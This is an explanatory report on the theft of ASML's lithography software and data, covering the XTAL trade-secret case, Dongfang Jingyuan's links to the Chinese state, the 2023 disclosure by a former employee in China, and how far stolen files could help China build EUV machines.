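# Theft of ASML technology linked to China, and its part in Dutch export controls

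## What did XTAL take from ASML, and what did the US court decide?

ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven, makes lithography machines, which use light to print chip patterns onto silicon wafers. Two thefts of its know-how have links to China. In the first, engineers at an ASML subsidiary in California took software source code to a start-up called XTAL, and in 2019 a California court ordered XTAL to pay ASML $845 million. In the second, which ASML disclosed in February 2023, an employee in China took technical data. A common claim is that the two thefts helped cause the Dutch limits on selling chip machines to China.

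A lithography machine projects light from a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, which let a chipmaker fit more transistors onto a chip. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type, mostly use light of 193 or 248 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers rely on EUV to make the most advanced processors, including the ones that train and run AI systems. Only ASML makes EUV machines, as BNN Bloomberg noted in its coverage of the later theft. ASML also held more than 90% of the whole $17.1 billion lithography market in 2021, according to a June 2022 Bloomberg investigation hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

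Both trade secret law and export controls can apply to this technology. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Source code, the text of a program as programmers write it, is a typical example. Courts can punish misappropriation, which means wrongfully acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret. Where an export control applies, a company needs a licence from its government before it may send the goods, software or technical data abroad, even if it owns the technology.

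### The software

XTAL wanted software for optical proximity correction, or OPC. When a chipmaker prints a very small square, light spreads as it leaves the mask and forms a blob with rounded corners on the wafer. OPC software calculates this blur in advance and adds small tabs to the corners of the square on the mask, so that the printed shape comes out close to square. On a real chip, the software has to do this for an enormous number of shapes, each of which also disturbs the light around its neighbours.

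Yu Cao, an ASML executive who had managed the division that develops the software, told the jury that without OPC the pattern would be "totally scummed" and the chip would not work. The board of ASML (2019) said on 17 April that the business, which it called Process Window Enhancement, brought in less than 1% of annual revenue. It also rejected press suggestions that the theft had touched the company's core technology. The Register's *Dutch chip-making specialist ASML rifles through pockets of rival XTAL* identified the product as Tachyon SMO. The board's point about core technology is fair in that the software is a separate product from the machines. But Cao's testimony shows that share of revenue is a poor measure of the software's importance, because a customer with a $170 million machine and no OPC could not print small circuits accurately.

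### How the code left the company

ASML had acquired the software in 2007 by buying Brion, a Californian company. Zongchang Yu, an engineer who had studied in China and worked mostly in Japan and the United States, left ASML in 2012. In January 2014 he incorporated XTAL in an office park near San Jose airport, and a month later he founded Dongfang Jingyuan Electron in Beijing. Eric Wiebes, then the Dutch minister of economic affairs and climate policy, wrote in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2019), that according to XTAL's website its investors were Finest Sino, a subsidiary of the Hong Kong-registered China Oriental Group, and from 2016 an investment arm of Samsung. China Oriental's main business is steel.

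Yu recruited engineers who had worked on OPC at ASML. When they left, they assured their managers that they would be working on unrelated technologies, according to trial testimony reported by Bloomberg. ASML alleged in its complaint that XTAL had induced several people to work for it while ASML still employed them, and to copy trade secrets onto hard drives for XTAL's benefit (summarised by Grimes, 2018, for the law firm Winston & Strawn in *California Jury Awards More Than … Million in Trade Secret Theft Case*).

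Song Lan, a director of engineering, resigned in August 2015, and ASML then examined his computer. According to ASML's later filing in XTAL's bankruptcy, Lan had been working for both companies at the same time and had downloaded ASML files, including OPC source code, to a hard drive that he took to his new job as XTAL's vice president of engineering. ASML reported similar violations by other people who had moved to XTAL. It sued in 2016, after XTAL began to market its own OPC software.

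Accounts differ on when the theft took place. Wiebes dated it to 2014. ASML (2019) dated it to 2015 in a press release of 11 April, and the board gave the same year six days later. 2015 is the better date because ASML ran the investigation and Lan did not leave until August 2015. However, several people did the copying, and they may not all have done it in the same year.

### The evidence at trial

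Grimes wrote that the court required XTAL to surrender computers, source code and other devices for inspection during the lawsuit, and that ASML's information was found among them. Wanyu Li, a former ASML employee who became XTAL's IT director, had the most. ASML's forensic experts testified that Li had downloaded all 2 million lines of the OPC software's source code to a hard drive. They also found evidence that Li immediately used the code at XTAL, uploading part of it to a server of GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. About 30 engineers at XTAL and Dongfang Jingyuan could access it there.

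Some of the evidence was gone before the experts could read it. According to ASML's bankruptcy filing, Lan ran a wiper program on his hard drive after ASML told XTAL that it intended to sue, and erased as much as 61 gigabytes of data. Two million lines of code, at 40 characters a line, take up less than a tenth of a gigabyte, so the erased data could have included a great deal of ASML's material, or it could have been mostly unrelated files. Lan did not explain the erasure in court because XTAL's lawyers objected to the question, and ASML's lawyers said that they never learned the full scope of what he had done. Li broke the circuit board of his own drive into pieces before handing it to XTAL's lawyers on the eve of the trial, and the judge told the jury that Li had admitted destroying evidence.

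Lan said he took the code by accident. He testified that he had backed up his ASML email to save personal data, and that the code was in an attachment to a message he never opened.

Donald Putterman, XTAL's lawyer, did not defend Li, whose conduct he called illegal and "off the charts". He argued that nobody at XTAL knew Li had the code, and that the company never used it or made money from it. The upload weakens this defence, though access to a file does not prove that anyone opened it. Yu's emails weakened it more. ASML's experts testified that Yu was on messages in which his employees discussed using ASML's source code to speed up their own development, and that he had copies of confidential technical manuals and emailed them to his staff. "It is very good reference for our modeling work," Yu wrote in one email. He told the court that at the time he saw no problem with using some internal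 ASML materials as a guide. A juror could therefore accept Putterman's account of Li's drive and still find against XTAL because of the manuals and emails.

The Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, working partly from the Californian court papers, reported that the former employees also took price strategies (DutchNews, 2019).

### Samsung's contract

In January 2016, two years after its founding, XTAL won a $27 million contract to supply OPC software to Samsung, a longtime customer of ASML. ASML said it had spent 10 years and $100 million developing the same technology. Its lead lawyer, Patrick Ryan, told the jury that XTAL had been so quick because it knew in advance which approaches would fail. This argument could hold even if XTAL's product contained no copied code, because knowing which approaches to skip can save years of work.

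Samsung was also a part-owner of XTAL, with a 30% stake from 2016, according to NL Times' *Not China, but Samsung behind espionage at ASML, CEO suggests* (2019). The headline went further than ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who had said on Dutch television that XTAL used the stolen products to serve "our largest Korean customer". ASML (2019) rejected that interpretation in an announcement on 17 April. It supported Samsung's denial of any malicious part in the affair and said a few former ASML employees had taken the initiative.

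It is less clear whether ASML lost Samsung's business for this software. NL Times reported that it did. The board said that the deal between Samsung and XTAL was "thwarted" and that ASML lost nothing. In May, however, the company wrote of customers that XTAL had "initially lured away, or tried to lure away". Most likely, Samsung did sign with XTAL, but the deal ended before ASML lost much revenue.

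### The verdict and the $845 million

On 28 November 2018, a jury in the Santa Clara County Superior Court found for ASML on all five counts. It found that XTAL had misappropriated trade secrets, induced ASML's employees to breach their contracts, helped them breach their duty of loyalty, and violated California's Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, a state law against taking or misusing computer data. The jury also found that ASML had "made reasonable efforts under the circumstances" to keep its secrets, which was necessary for them to count as trade secrets. It found XTAL's conduct malicious on every count, which made punitive damages possible. Such damages are meant to punish the wrongdoer rather than compensate for a loss.

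The jury awarded ASML $223 million for "unjust enrichment", and a further $1.2 million for what it had spent investigating the theft. A court can value a stolen secret by what the owner lost, such as sales, or by what the taker gained. ASML could show little loss, but XTAL had saved the cost of research and development, however much software it sold. The award could therefore be more than eight times the value of the Samsung contract. It was also more than twice the $100 million that ASML said it had spent, and neither ASML's statements nor Grimes's note explains how the jury calculated the award.

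ASML gave inconsistent accounts of the basis for the award. Its press release of 11 April linked the unjust enrichment to "lost sales opportunities". By 17 April the board wrote that there was no actual damage to speak of and that avoided development costs were the main reason for the award. The later account matches the company's announcement of the final judgment and the minister's letter.

That judgment came on 3 May 2019, and the total had risen to $845 million. ASML (2019) announced it the next day and again named XTAL's saved development costs as the main reason for the amount. Wiebes wrote that the sum consisted of unjust enrichment and punitive damages. Grimes (2019) wrote in *Court Finally Awards ASML $845 Million in Damages and an Injunction* that it also repaid ASML's investigation costs. None of the three gave a breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the increase was punitive.

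Several press reports got details of the case wrong. DutchNews' *ASML says ‘small’ espionage incident could have been handled better* (2019) put the jury's award at $233 million and called XTAL a Chinese firm. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Court Awards $854m to Dutch Chip Maker ASML* swaps two digits of the judgment in its headline and mistakes XTAL for a maker of virtual reality headsets.

### Bankruptcy and settlement

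After the verdict, but before the trial court could enter a judgment, XTAL filed for bankruptcy under chapter 11, which lets a company reorganise or sell its assets under a court's protection. The filing automatically halted ASML's case, as it does most lawsuits against a company in bankruptcy. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of California (2019) listed two requests from ASML for a hearing on 24 January. One was to lift the halt, which XTAL opposed, and the other was to send the case back to the state court so that the trial could finish. ASML opposed XTAL's request for permission to wind up or abandon a Chinese subsidiary.

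By the hearing of 14 February, XTAL had also asked to auction its patents and software free of other parties' claims, according to the calendar of the same U.S. Bankruptcy Court. ASML objected, as did the US Trustee, the federal official who supervises bankruptcies. ASML had argued at trial that XTAL's products contained ASML's trade secrets, and an auction could have given those secrets to the highest bidder. ASML blocked the sale, van Gerven reported in *Court quadruples ASML’s damages in XTAL case*. The bankruptcy court then returned the lawsuit to the trial court, which entered the judgment.

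Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, had told shareholders in April that the chance of recovering any damages from XTAL was nil, DutchNews reported. ASML and XTAL reached a settlement, which the bankruptcy court approved. According to Wiebes, XTAL handed over all its patents and the hard drives with its source code, and neither XTAL nor its employees could work in the same line of business for three years. The trial court also issued an injunction that forbade XTAL to develop the software that ASML considered contaminated and allowed ASML to inform XTAL's actual and potential customers of the verdict. The settlement ended the appeal, so the appeal court never reviewed the size of the award.

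Wiebes concluded that these measures had undone the advantage that XTAL and the former employees had gained. That is clearly true of XTAL as a business, but less certain for the know-how. Engineers at Dongfang Jingyuan had been able to open part of the code, and neither ASML's announcement nor the minister's letter mentions any restriction on that company. The three-year ban would have expired in 2022 anyway.

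ASML did not mention the lawsuit in its accounts, and most shareholders learned of it only in April 2019, from Het Financieele Dagblad. *ASML Wins $845 Million Trade-Theft Case Against Bankrupt XTAL* (Proper, 2019) reports that the story drew protests from shareholders and politicians. Wennink told the annual meeting that the board had thought it a minor affair. The Dutch investors' association VEB (2019) reported that even ASML's supervisory board, which oversees the management, had long been unaware of it. Management argued that the business was small, the loss close to zero and the award uncollectable, which is sound enough as accounting. Wiebes, however, took the court's judgment as a sign that the stolen information was of considerable value.

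### The criminal cases

The lawsuit was a civil case, so the court could order payment but not imprisonment. ASML's lawyers also took their evidence to the district attorney of Santa Clara County, who in April 2019 charged Yu, Li and Lan with theft of trade secrets. When officers went to arrest the three men in May, Yu had already left for China.

Li and Lan pleaded guilty to taking computer data, Li to a felony and Lan to a misdemeanour, a less serious offence. Li received seven months of electronic monitoring and Lan received 90 days of community service, the prosecutor, Erin West, told Bloomberg. Lan's plea is hard to reconcile with his testimony about an accidental backup, although defendants sometimes accept a minor conviction to end a case. The California warrant for Yu was still outstanding in June 2022. By then he was running Dongfang Jingyuan in Beijing, and no criminal court had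 heard the allegation that he organised the thefts.

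## Was the Chinese state behind the XTAL theft?

Nobody has proved that the Chinese state was behind the theft. ASML's lawyers told the Californian court in 2018 that the theft served the Chinese government, but ASML's chief executive rejected the idea in April 2019. There is much better evidence that Chinese state bodies supported Dongfang Jingyuan, the Beijing company that Yu founded a month after XTAL, and that they kept supporting it after XTAL lost in court.

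### Who owned XTAL and Dongfang

China Oriental Group, a steel company, invested in both XTAL and Dongfang. Its investment in XTAL was made through a subsidiary. It owned more than half of Dongfang until 2019, according to data from Datenna, a Dutch firm that tracks the ownership of Chinese companies, which Bloomberg published in the investigation hosted by CSET. China Oriental has since sold its stake in Dongfang, as other investors came in.

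Press reports describe the structure differently. Bits&Chips' *Chinese government implicated in tech theft at ASML (update)*, following the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, called XTAL a subsidiary of Dongfang, but XTAL's website does not list Dongfang among its investors. In either version, China Oriental has an interest in both companies. Ryan, ASML's lead lawyer, told the court that the two were essentially the same. Engineers at both could open the stolen code on one server, which supports his claim.

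China Oriental's money is not state money, though. Ryan linked the company to the state through its chairman and chief executive, Jingyuan Han, whose company biography lists several Communist Party roles. Ryan alleged that Yu set up both companies at Han's direction, to collect government incentives while delivering technology for China's semiconductor initiative, a $150 billion programme that began in 2014, the year Yu founded them. China Oriental did not reply to Bloomberg's questions. Han's alleged direction is the only thing that connects someone close to the party with the founding of XTAL, and it rests on a lawyer's argument. Party roles are common among the heads of large Chinese companies, so Han's roles show that he had access to officials, but not that any official asked for anything.

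### What Dongfang received from the state

Dongfang's own links to the state are easier to document. Yu founded the company in a government-funded industrial park in Beijing. In 2015, the year Lan left ASML with the source code, Dongfang agreed to do joint research with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics, the state's centre for work on semiconductors. The institute's director, Tianchun Ye, was also the chief scientist in charge of China's development of chipmaking equipment. Dongfang and the institute then formed a joint venture. Bloomberg took these facts from Chinese documents, and neither ASML nor Dongfang disputed them in its denials.

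The claim that Dongfang received subsidies rests on press reporting and arguments in court. On 11 April 2019, Het Financieele Dagblad published an article, based on its own research and Californian court documents, under a headline about Chinese spies stealing ASML's secrets. According to DutchNews' English summary, *Chinese spies steal secrets from Dutch chip maker ASML* (2019), the newspaper found that Dongfang had ties to the Chinese ministry of science and technology and had received subsidies for a project to strengthen China's position in chipmaking machinery. XTAL and Dongfang would not comment. The newspaper wrote that the people who took the files had "indirect ties" to the ministry. This is a weak basis for calling them spies, because any engineer whose employer receives a ministry grant has an indirect tie to that ministry.

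In 2019, the year California charged him, Yu appeared on the reviewing stand, which was reserved for invited guests, at the military parade for the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic. A 2020 book of interviews with Chinese technology entrepreneurs called him a "flagbearer" for the industry. In it, Yu said he dreamed of helping China make its own OPC software and break the foreign monopoly. In May 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology named Dongfang a "little giant", a title for promising start-ups that often precedes large investments. These honours show that the American judgment did not harm Yu's standing with Chinese officials. They are poor evidence of what the state did in 2014 and 2015, because a government can reward a company for its results without having ordered the theft behind them or even known about it.

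American security officials describe a method of this looser kind, in which Beijing offers inducements, well-placed employees steal, and the victims often keep quiet to protect their sales in China. Anna Puglisi, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Bloomberg that single cases can look anecdotal, but that the government's role becomes visible when one compares them. Such a pattern makes state encouragement more likely in the XTAL case. It cannot show that an official encouraged Yu in particular, because an engineer who hoped for a share of a $150 billion programme would probably not have needed encouragement.

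### ASML's two accounts

ASML's lawyers and its management described the theft very differently. The table compares the lawyers' arguments at the 2018 trial, as Bloomberg reported them from the transcripts, with the company's public statements in April 2019.

| | ASML's lawyers at trial, 2018 | ASML's public statements, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To obtain ASML's technology and transfer it to China, and to become "ASML in China" | To build a competing product and sell it to a customer in South Korea |
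| People responsible | Yu, acting at Han's direction | "A handful" of employees in Silicon Valley, of various nationalities, who wanted to enrich themselves |
| Money | Dongfang received Chinese government funds, and XTAL was "intimately involved" | XTAL's funding came from South Korea and China |
| The Chinese government | "A plot to get technology for the Chinese government" | No "national conspiracy"; talk of one is "wide speculation" |

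The jury never decided between these accounts. ASML's lawyers tried to introduce evidence that they said would support their claims about China. Putterman, XTAL's lawyer, objected that ASML was repeatedly trying to prejudice the jury by bringing up China indirectly. The judge told ASML to concentrate on its allegations against XTAL, the American company. The verdict therefore covers what XTAL did with ASML's secrets, not whether the Chinese government wanted them. No court has tested ASML's evidence about Dongfang's funding.

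One explanation for the change of tone is commercial. Het Financieele Dagblad described China as an important market with enormous potential for growth, and by 2022 it was ASML's third-largest. It still accounted for roughly 16% of net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML's denial shows that it had this market in mind. The press release of 11 April quoted Wennink as resenting any suggestion that the theft should affect ASML's business in China. He also welcomed recent talks in which China had promised to protect foreign companies' intellectual property better. Yet Het Financieele Dagblad reported that senior people at ASML were worried about China's approach to intellectual property. Nick Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage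 cases, told Bloomberg that China had put ASML in "an extraordinarily awkward position" and that many companies go to great lengths to hide such thefts.

The other explanation is that the evidence of a plot was thin and that Wennink described it more soberly than the lawyers had. The lawyers were asking a jury to find malice, which is easier to believe if there was a plot on behalf of a foreign government. Wennink's version also fits XTAL's only known large sale, which was to Samsung. A scheme intended only to supply China would not have needed a Korean customer, although the income could have paid for work that Dongfang also used.

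Both statements came from people with something to gain, so neither is strong evidence without supporting documents. They also conflict less than they seem to, since employees can steal to enrich themselves and expect some of the money to come from Chinese subsidies. They disagree mainly about whether anyone in the government took part in the plan, and the lawyers' public remarks on this are vague. A plot to get technology *for* a government can go ahead without that government's knowledge. Andrew Winetroub, another of ASML's lawyers, said only that the conduct was consistent with a broader Chinese strategy.

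The commercial explanation also has a limit. ASML's annual report for 2021 named Dongfang as a possible infringer and linked it to XTAL, when ASML still had a great deal of business in China to lose. Its management was evidently willing to accuse a Chinese company in public, though it has not accused the Chinese state.

### What the Dutch and Chinese governments said

Wiebes, the Dutch economy minister, gave parliament his view twice in 2019. In his ministry's letter of 29 May, he wrote that he had no indications that a foreign government was directly involved, but that the case resembled known espionage targets and methods. He referred members to the annual report of the AIVD, the civilian intelligence service.

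On 3 July Wiebes answered written questions from two Christian Democratic MPs, Van den Berg and Amhaouch. He repeated the finding almost word for word, but now specified that the resemblance was to known Chinese espionage targets and methods (Wiebes, 2019). He added that, according to both the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD, China posed the greatest threat of economic espionage. The MPs asked whether the foreign minister would raise the case with the Chinese ambassador. Wiebes replied that there were no indications of direct Chinese involvement in this case, and that the government was raising its general concerns about espionage through the European Union.

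This finding does not establish that China had no part in the theft. Wiebes's letter cites XTAL's website, the American court cases and ASML's statements, including the company's assurance that it had seen no sign of Chinese government involvement. He treated the theft as a matter for the American authorities to prosecute if they saw cause, and neither document mentions a Dutch investigation. The word "direct" also leaves open the possibility of subsidies or other encouragement. Still, Wiebes was answering for the justice minister too, and a government with firm intelligence of a Chinese operation would have had to choose its words very carefully to write what he wrote.

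The Christian Democrats also asked about what they called a Chinese hack in 2015 of Brion, the ASML subsidiary that developed the OPC software. Wiebes confirmed the hack, but wrote that ASML had repelled it in time, that it had done no damage, and that ASML had since spent tens of millions of euros on better protection. He neither confirmed nor disputed that the hackers were Chinese. If they were, the timing would suggest a link with XTAL, because Brion engineers were copying code for XTAL that same year. But Wiebes did not say what the hackers were after, and nothing in his answers connects them with XTAL.

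China's foreign ministry denied the allegations in 2022, telling Bloomberg they were "malicious hype". It said that anti-China politicians in the United States were using the issue of intellectual property theft to tarnish the country, and that China's technological achievements had not come from stealing. The ministry did not address Yu, the subsidies or the joint venture in its statement.

### Dongfang after the verdict

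XTAL closed, but Dongfang carried on with the same kind of software. In 2019 the Chinese authorities granted it a broad patent that includes OPC. ASML had received XTAL's patents in that year's settlement, but Dongfang was a separate company. The grant is weak evidence of where the technology came from, because patent examiners check whether an invention is new and do not normally investigate how the applicant obtained it.

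Early in 2021 ASML learned of reports that Dongfang was marketing products in China that might infringe ASML's rights. ASML disclosed this in its annual report, published in February 2022 and quoted in the Taipei Times. It had asked certain customers not to aid Dongfang, had informed the Chinese authorities of its concerns, and was "ready to take legal action if appropriate". The request to customers carried considerable weight because no chipmaker wants to fall out with ASML. *Chinese Lithography Firm Rebukes ASML Over Patent Infringement Claims*, in Tom's Hardware, suggested that ASML had perhaps been hasty.

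Dongfang replied within days that it had complied with Chinese laws and regulations since its founding, relied on independent research and development, and respected intellectual property. It also hinted that it might sue over "false information". The reply is hard to reconcile with the trial testimony that Dongfang's engineers had access to part of ASML's code, although that testimony does not show that the products on sale in 2021 contained any of that code. ASML does not appear to have sued Dongfang in China, and whether Dongfang infringed ASML's intellectual property remains unresolved.

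Investors still backed Dongfang, which raised almost $140 million in private capital, according to Van Gerven in *Chinese company that stole IP from ASML raises $140M*. Van Gerven added that Dongfang reportedly continued to sell the OPC software, although its website did not list it. The money was for research and for factories to make inspection equipment, which uses electron beams to find defects on a wafer. Dongfang competes with ASML in this market too. ASML is one of the foreign companies that dominate it, according to 集微网, a Chinese trade news site. A Dongfang product director told the site that the company had shipped 60 of the machines.

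In December 2024 the US government added Dongfang to its Entity List, which names organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to. Dongfang was one of 140 additions meant to restrict China's ability to make advanced chips for AI and other computing, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The notice in the Federal Register (2024) gives reasons for the additions as a group, including work on advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and support for Military-Civil Fusion, a Chinese policy of using civilian industry to strengthen the armed forces. The notice joins these reasons with "and/or", so a company could be listed for its work on equipment alone. None of the reasons concerns stolen trade secrets, so the listing is not evidence that the US government had reached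 a view on the XTAL theft.

Dongfang has since applied to sell shares on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, and hopes to raise 2.5 billion yuan. On 16 July 2026 the application reached the stage at which the exchange questions the applicant, according to Zhitong Finance's *Dongfang Jingyuan Science and Technology Innovation Board's IPO has been inquired* (2026). The prospectus describes a business in inspection equipment and chip-manufacturing software, a category that includes OPC. The company is unprofitable despite official favour. Revenue fell from about 375 million in 2024 to 317 million in 2025 (the English version prints a dollar sign, but the figures are probably in yuan, like the losses). The net loss more than tripled to 478 million yuan, and the ratio of debts to assets rose from 52% to 82%.

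## What did ASML disclose in February 2023, and how much could the data help a rival?

ASML disclosed its second loss in one paragraph on page 66 of its *Annual Report 2022*, among the risks from cyberattacks. The press release of 15 February 2023, in which ASML (2023) announced the report, did not mention the theft. In the report, ASML wrote that a "(now) former employee in China" had misappropriated "data relating to proprietary technology". It had started an internal review and, based on initial findings, did not consider the loss material to its business. It had also reported the incident to the "relevant authorities", because the theft might have broken export control regulations. ASML did not name the employee or the authorities, or describe the data further.

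In company reports, a loss is material if it is large enough to matter to investors. Computable, a Dutch-language technology magazine, explained that ASML was therefore referring to its financial results, and that China might still benefit from the data. ASML also made its judgement about materiality before finishing its review. In the XTAL case, ASML's experts described the copied files in open court, but no public record shows what the man in China took.

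### Why copying a file can break export rules

Export controls on a machine usually also cover the technical information needed to develop, make or use it. Otherwise, a company barred from shipping the machine could email the drawings instead. A company may therefore need a licence to send a controlled file abroad, or to let someone in another country open it on a server, even if that person is its own employee.

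Because the employee was already in China, he could have broken the rules in at least two ways. He could have given someone without permission data that ASML was allowed to share with its Chinese office. Or he could have opened files that ASML was not allowed to share with that office, in which case the breach would have come when the data reached him. ASML has not said which it suspected, or whether he passed the data on at all.

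The theft could also get ASML itself into trouble with regulators. Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Discloses Potential Export Violations, Not Expecting Dutch Controls for 'Months'* treats the company as the possible violator. ASML likewise warned in its annual report that wrongdoing by employees could lead to fines and to "additional regulatory scrutiny or export control measures". American rules may have applied as well as Dutch ones, since ASML manufactures some of its products in Connecticut and California and part of its technical data may originate there. According to the Taipei Times, a person familiar with the details told Bloomberg that the US authorities knew of the incident.

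### What the press reported about the theft

On the day of the disclosure, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the data came from Teamcenter, a Siemens program in which ASML stores technical information about its machines. The software lets groups of employees work from a shared set of product data. One person said the man had taken information but no hardware. The sources asked for anonymity because the information was not public, according to South China Morning Post's *ASML stolen data came from chip machine repository with lithography systems details*. ASML declined to add to its statement.

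Later that month Bloomberg reported that investigators were looking at the man's potential ties to the Chinese government. The story's opening, reproduced in *Ex-ASML Employee Accused of Data Theft Is Being Probed* (Dissent, 2023), cites two people familiar with ASML's own investigation. They said it had identified him as having potential ties to a state-sponsored entity and as stealing the data on its behalf. The entity had a previous link to intellectual property theft, but the sources would not name it. This allegation of state involvement is more direct than any documented in the XTAL case, but the evidence is weaker than what the XTAL trial produced, because outsiders cannot test a claim from unnamed people about an unnamed organisation.

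In October 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the man had gone to work for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. NRC had several sources for this, according to Computable, but ASML would not confirm where he went. Huawei did not immediately respond to questions for Bloomberg's *Ex-ASML Staff Accused of Theft Went to Work for Huawei, NRC Says* (2023), and it was unclear whether he still worked there.

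Tyson's *Former ASML Employee Took Stolen Company Secrets to Huawei, Says Report* included the sharing of ASML's secrets with Huawei in its timeline of the case, but Bloomberg's summary of the same NRC article supports only the claim that the former employee went to work there. An engineer who steals files and then joins a rival probably brings them along, but nobody has shown publicly that Huawei received or used them. It would also be a mistake to assume that Huawei was the unnamed state-sponsored entity, since Bloomberg's October article mentioned both and did not equate them.

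The accounts differ slightly on timing. One of Bloomberg's sources said in February 2023 that the breach happened in "the past couple of months", while NRC's sources said the man left ASML abruptly and worked at Huawei for some time during 2022. Both can be right only if he left near the end of the year. Otherwise, the Bloomberg source may have been thinking of when ASML discovered the theft.

Techzine's *Former Chinese employee steals sensitive data from ASML* claims that the data concerned EUV technology, and cites the annual report. ASML's paragraph on the theft does not mention EUV. The claim may come from Bloomberg's description of the Teamcenter repository as containing details of systems critical to making some of the most advanced chips, but the man may have copied only a small part of the repository. ASML has also told Reuters that only selected employees can see EUV information,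 and it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so its staff there would have had little need for such data. He could still have obtained it, but the public evidence does not show that he did.

No prosecutor appears to have charged him, but a suspect who stays in China is much harder to bring to trial, so the lack of charges doesn't show that the evidence was poor. The Netherlands does prosecute such cases. A Dutch court later sentenced another former ASML employee to three years in prison for sharing company secrets with a contact in Russia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment for sharing company secrets*. That man had copied information from ASML and from NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. ASML's *Annual Report 2024* lists security and intellectual property rights among the risks that geopolitical tensions affect.

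### What stolen files can teach

Wennink told investors in 2023 that the stolen information was quite limited. He compared it to "one piece of a puzzle you don't have the box for". He had an interest in reassuring them. The South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML says ex-employee in China stole proprietary tech* said it was unclear whether the data could help anyone develop a lithography machine.

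How much stolen data helps a rival depends largely on the kind of file. XTAL could put stolen source code on a server and start working with it at once. Product databases such as Teamcenter typically hold drawings, parts lists and specifications. A drawing can give a rival a part's dimensions, material and tolerances, which saves measurement and some failed designs. It rarely shows how the supplier meets those tolerances, or which other designs ASML tried and gave up.

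Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) made a much fuller case for Wennink's view in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, an article in the national security publication War on the Rocks. They accept that blueprints, parts and foreign engineers can reveal some design choices and speed up work on a particular subsystem, but they argue that the hardest task is getting the subsystems to work together.

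An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Its mirrors are so smooth that one enlarged to the size of Germany would deviate by a tenth of a millimetre. The machine must produce continuously for months without heat from the laser or vibration from the moving mask disturbing the mirrors or any other part. Even passing traffic can push it out of tolerance. ASML learned to manage these interactions through decades of testing, failure and repair. Gilli and colleagues call this work "closer to art than to codified science". Much of what ASML learned is undocumented, and no single engineer knows all of it.

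Some of the knowledge a rival would need is held outside ASML. The machine has roughly 700,000 parts, counting those inside its subsystems, from about 5,000 suppliers, and ASML revises the specifications with those suppliers until the parts work. A chipmaker then needs materials and equipment that match the machine. Tokyo Electron, for instance, has essentially the whole market for the equipment that applies and develops the light-sensitive coating on EUV wafers. About 10,000 ASML engineers, trained for nearly a year, keep the machines running at customers' factories. A copied maintenance manual might not give a thief their practical experience. One engineer reportedly found a fault by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose, which would have stopped the machine if it had burst.

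This is a strong argument that a rival could not build a competitive EUV machine from stolen files, but it is less convincing about a machine that is merely useful. Gilli and colleagues measure success by commercial yield, reliability and output, but a government that wants chips for strategic reasons can tolerate high costs and frequent breakdowns. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, already makes 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines by printing several patterns on the same wafer in turn. Gilli and colleagues rightly call this method inefficient, but Huawei still sold a phone with a 7-nanometre Chinese chip in 2023.

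An older version of the argument is also out of date. CSET's *The Chip Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual Use Concerns* said that any Chinese firm would have to start EUV from scratch and was unlikely to build a machine in the foreseeable future. Builders who did not start from scratch have now reportedly produced a prototype in China.

### Hired engineers

Reuters described the prototype in a December 2025 investigation, available in Daily Sabah as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). According to two people with knowledge of the project, former ASML engineers built it in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. They completed it in early 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip.

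The same people said that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The recruits include recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, and some worked under false names. China offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses of at least 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000), according to government policy documents that Reuters reviewed. Lin Nan, who used to lead ASML's work on light sources, joined a state institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

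Hiring these people is not in itself theft. ASML told Reuters that it cannot control where former employees work, though their contracts still bind them to confidentiality. Engineers may use their general skills in a new job but not their former employer's secrets, a limit that is hard to enforce when they carry those secrets in memory. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had taken legal action against the engineers on the project. It did not report that they used stolen files, or connect the prototype with the 2023 disclosure.

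The reported state of the prototype fits Gilli and colleagues' argument fairly well. Former employees seem to have helped most with one subsystem, the light source. The optics still need much refinement, and the builders had to make the machine many times larger than ASML's to improve its power. But Jeff Koch of the research firm SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and only the timing was in doubt. He pointed out that China, unlike ASML, can work knowing that commercial EUV exists.

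### Acquired parts

The builders in Shenzhen also needed components. Reuters' sources said they salvaged some from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. The prototype reportedly also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, the Japanese lithography companies. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines, while a camera at each desk records their work. Having EUV components does not mean that China has a complete machine, and in June 2026 ASML denied an American suggestion that one had reached China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

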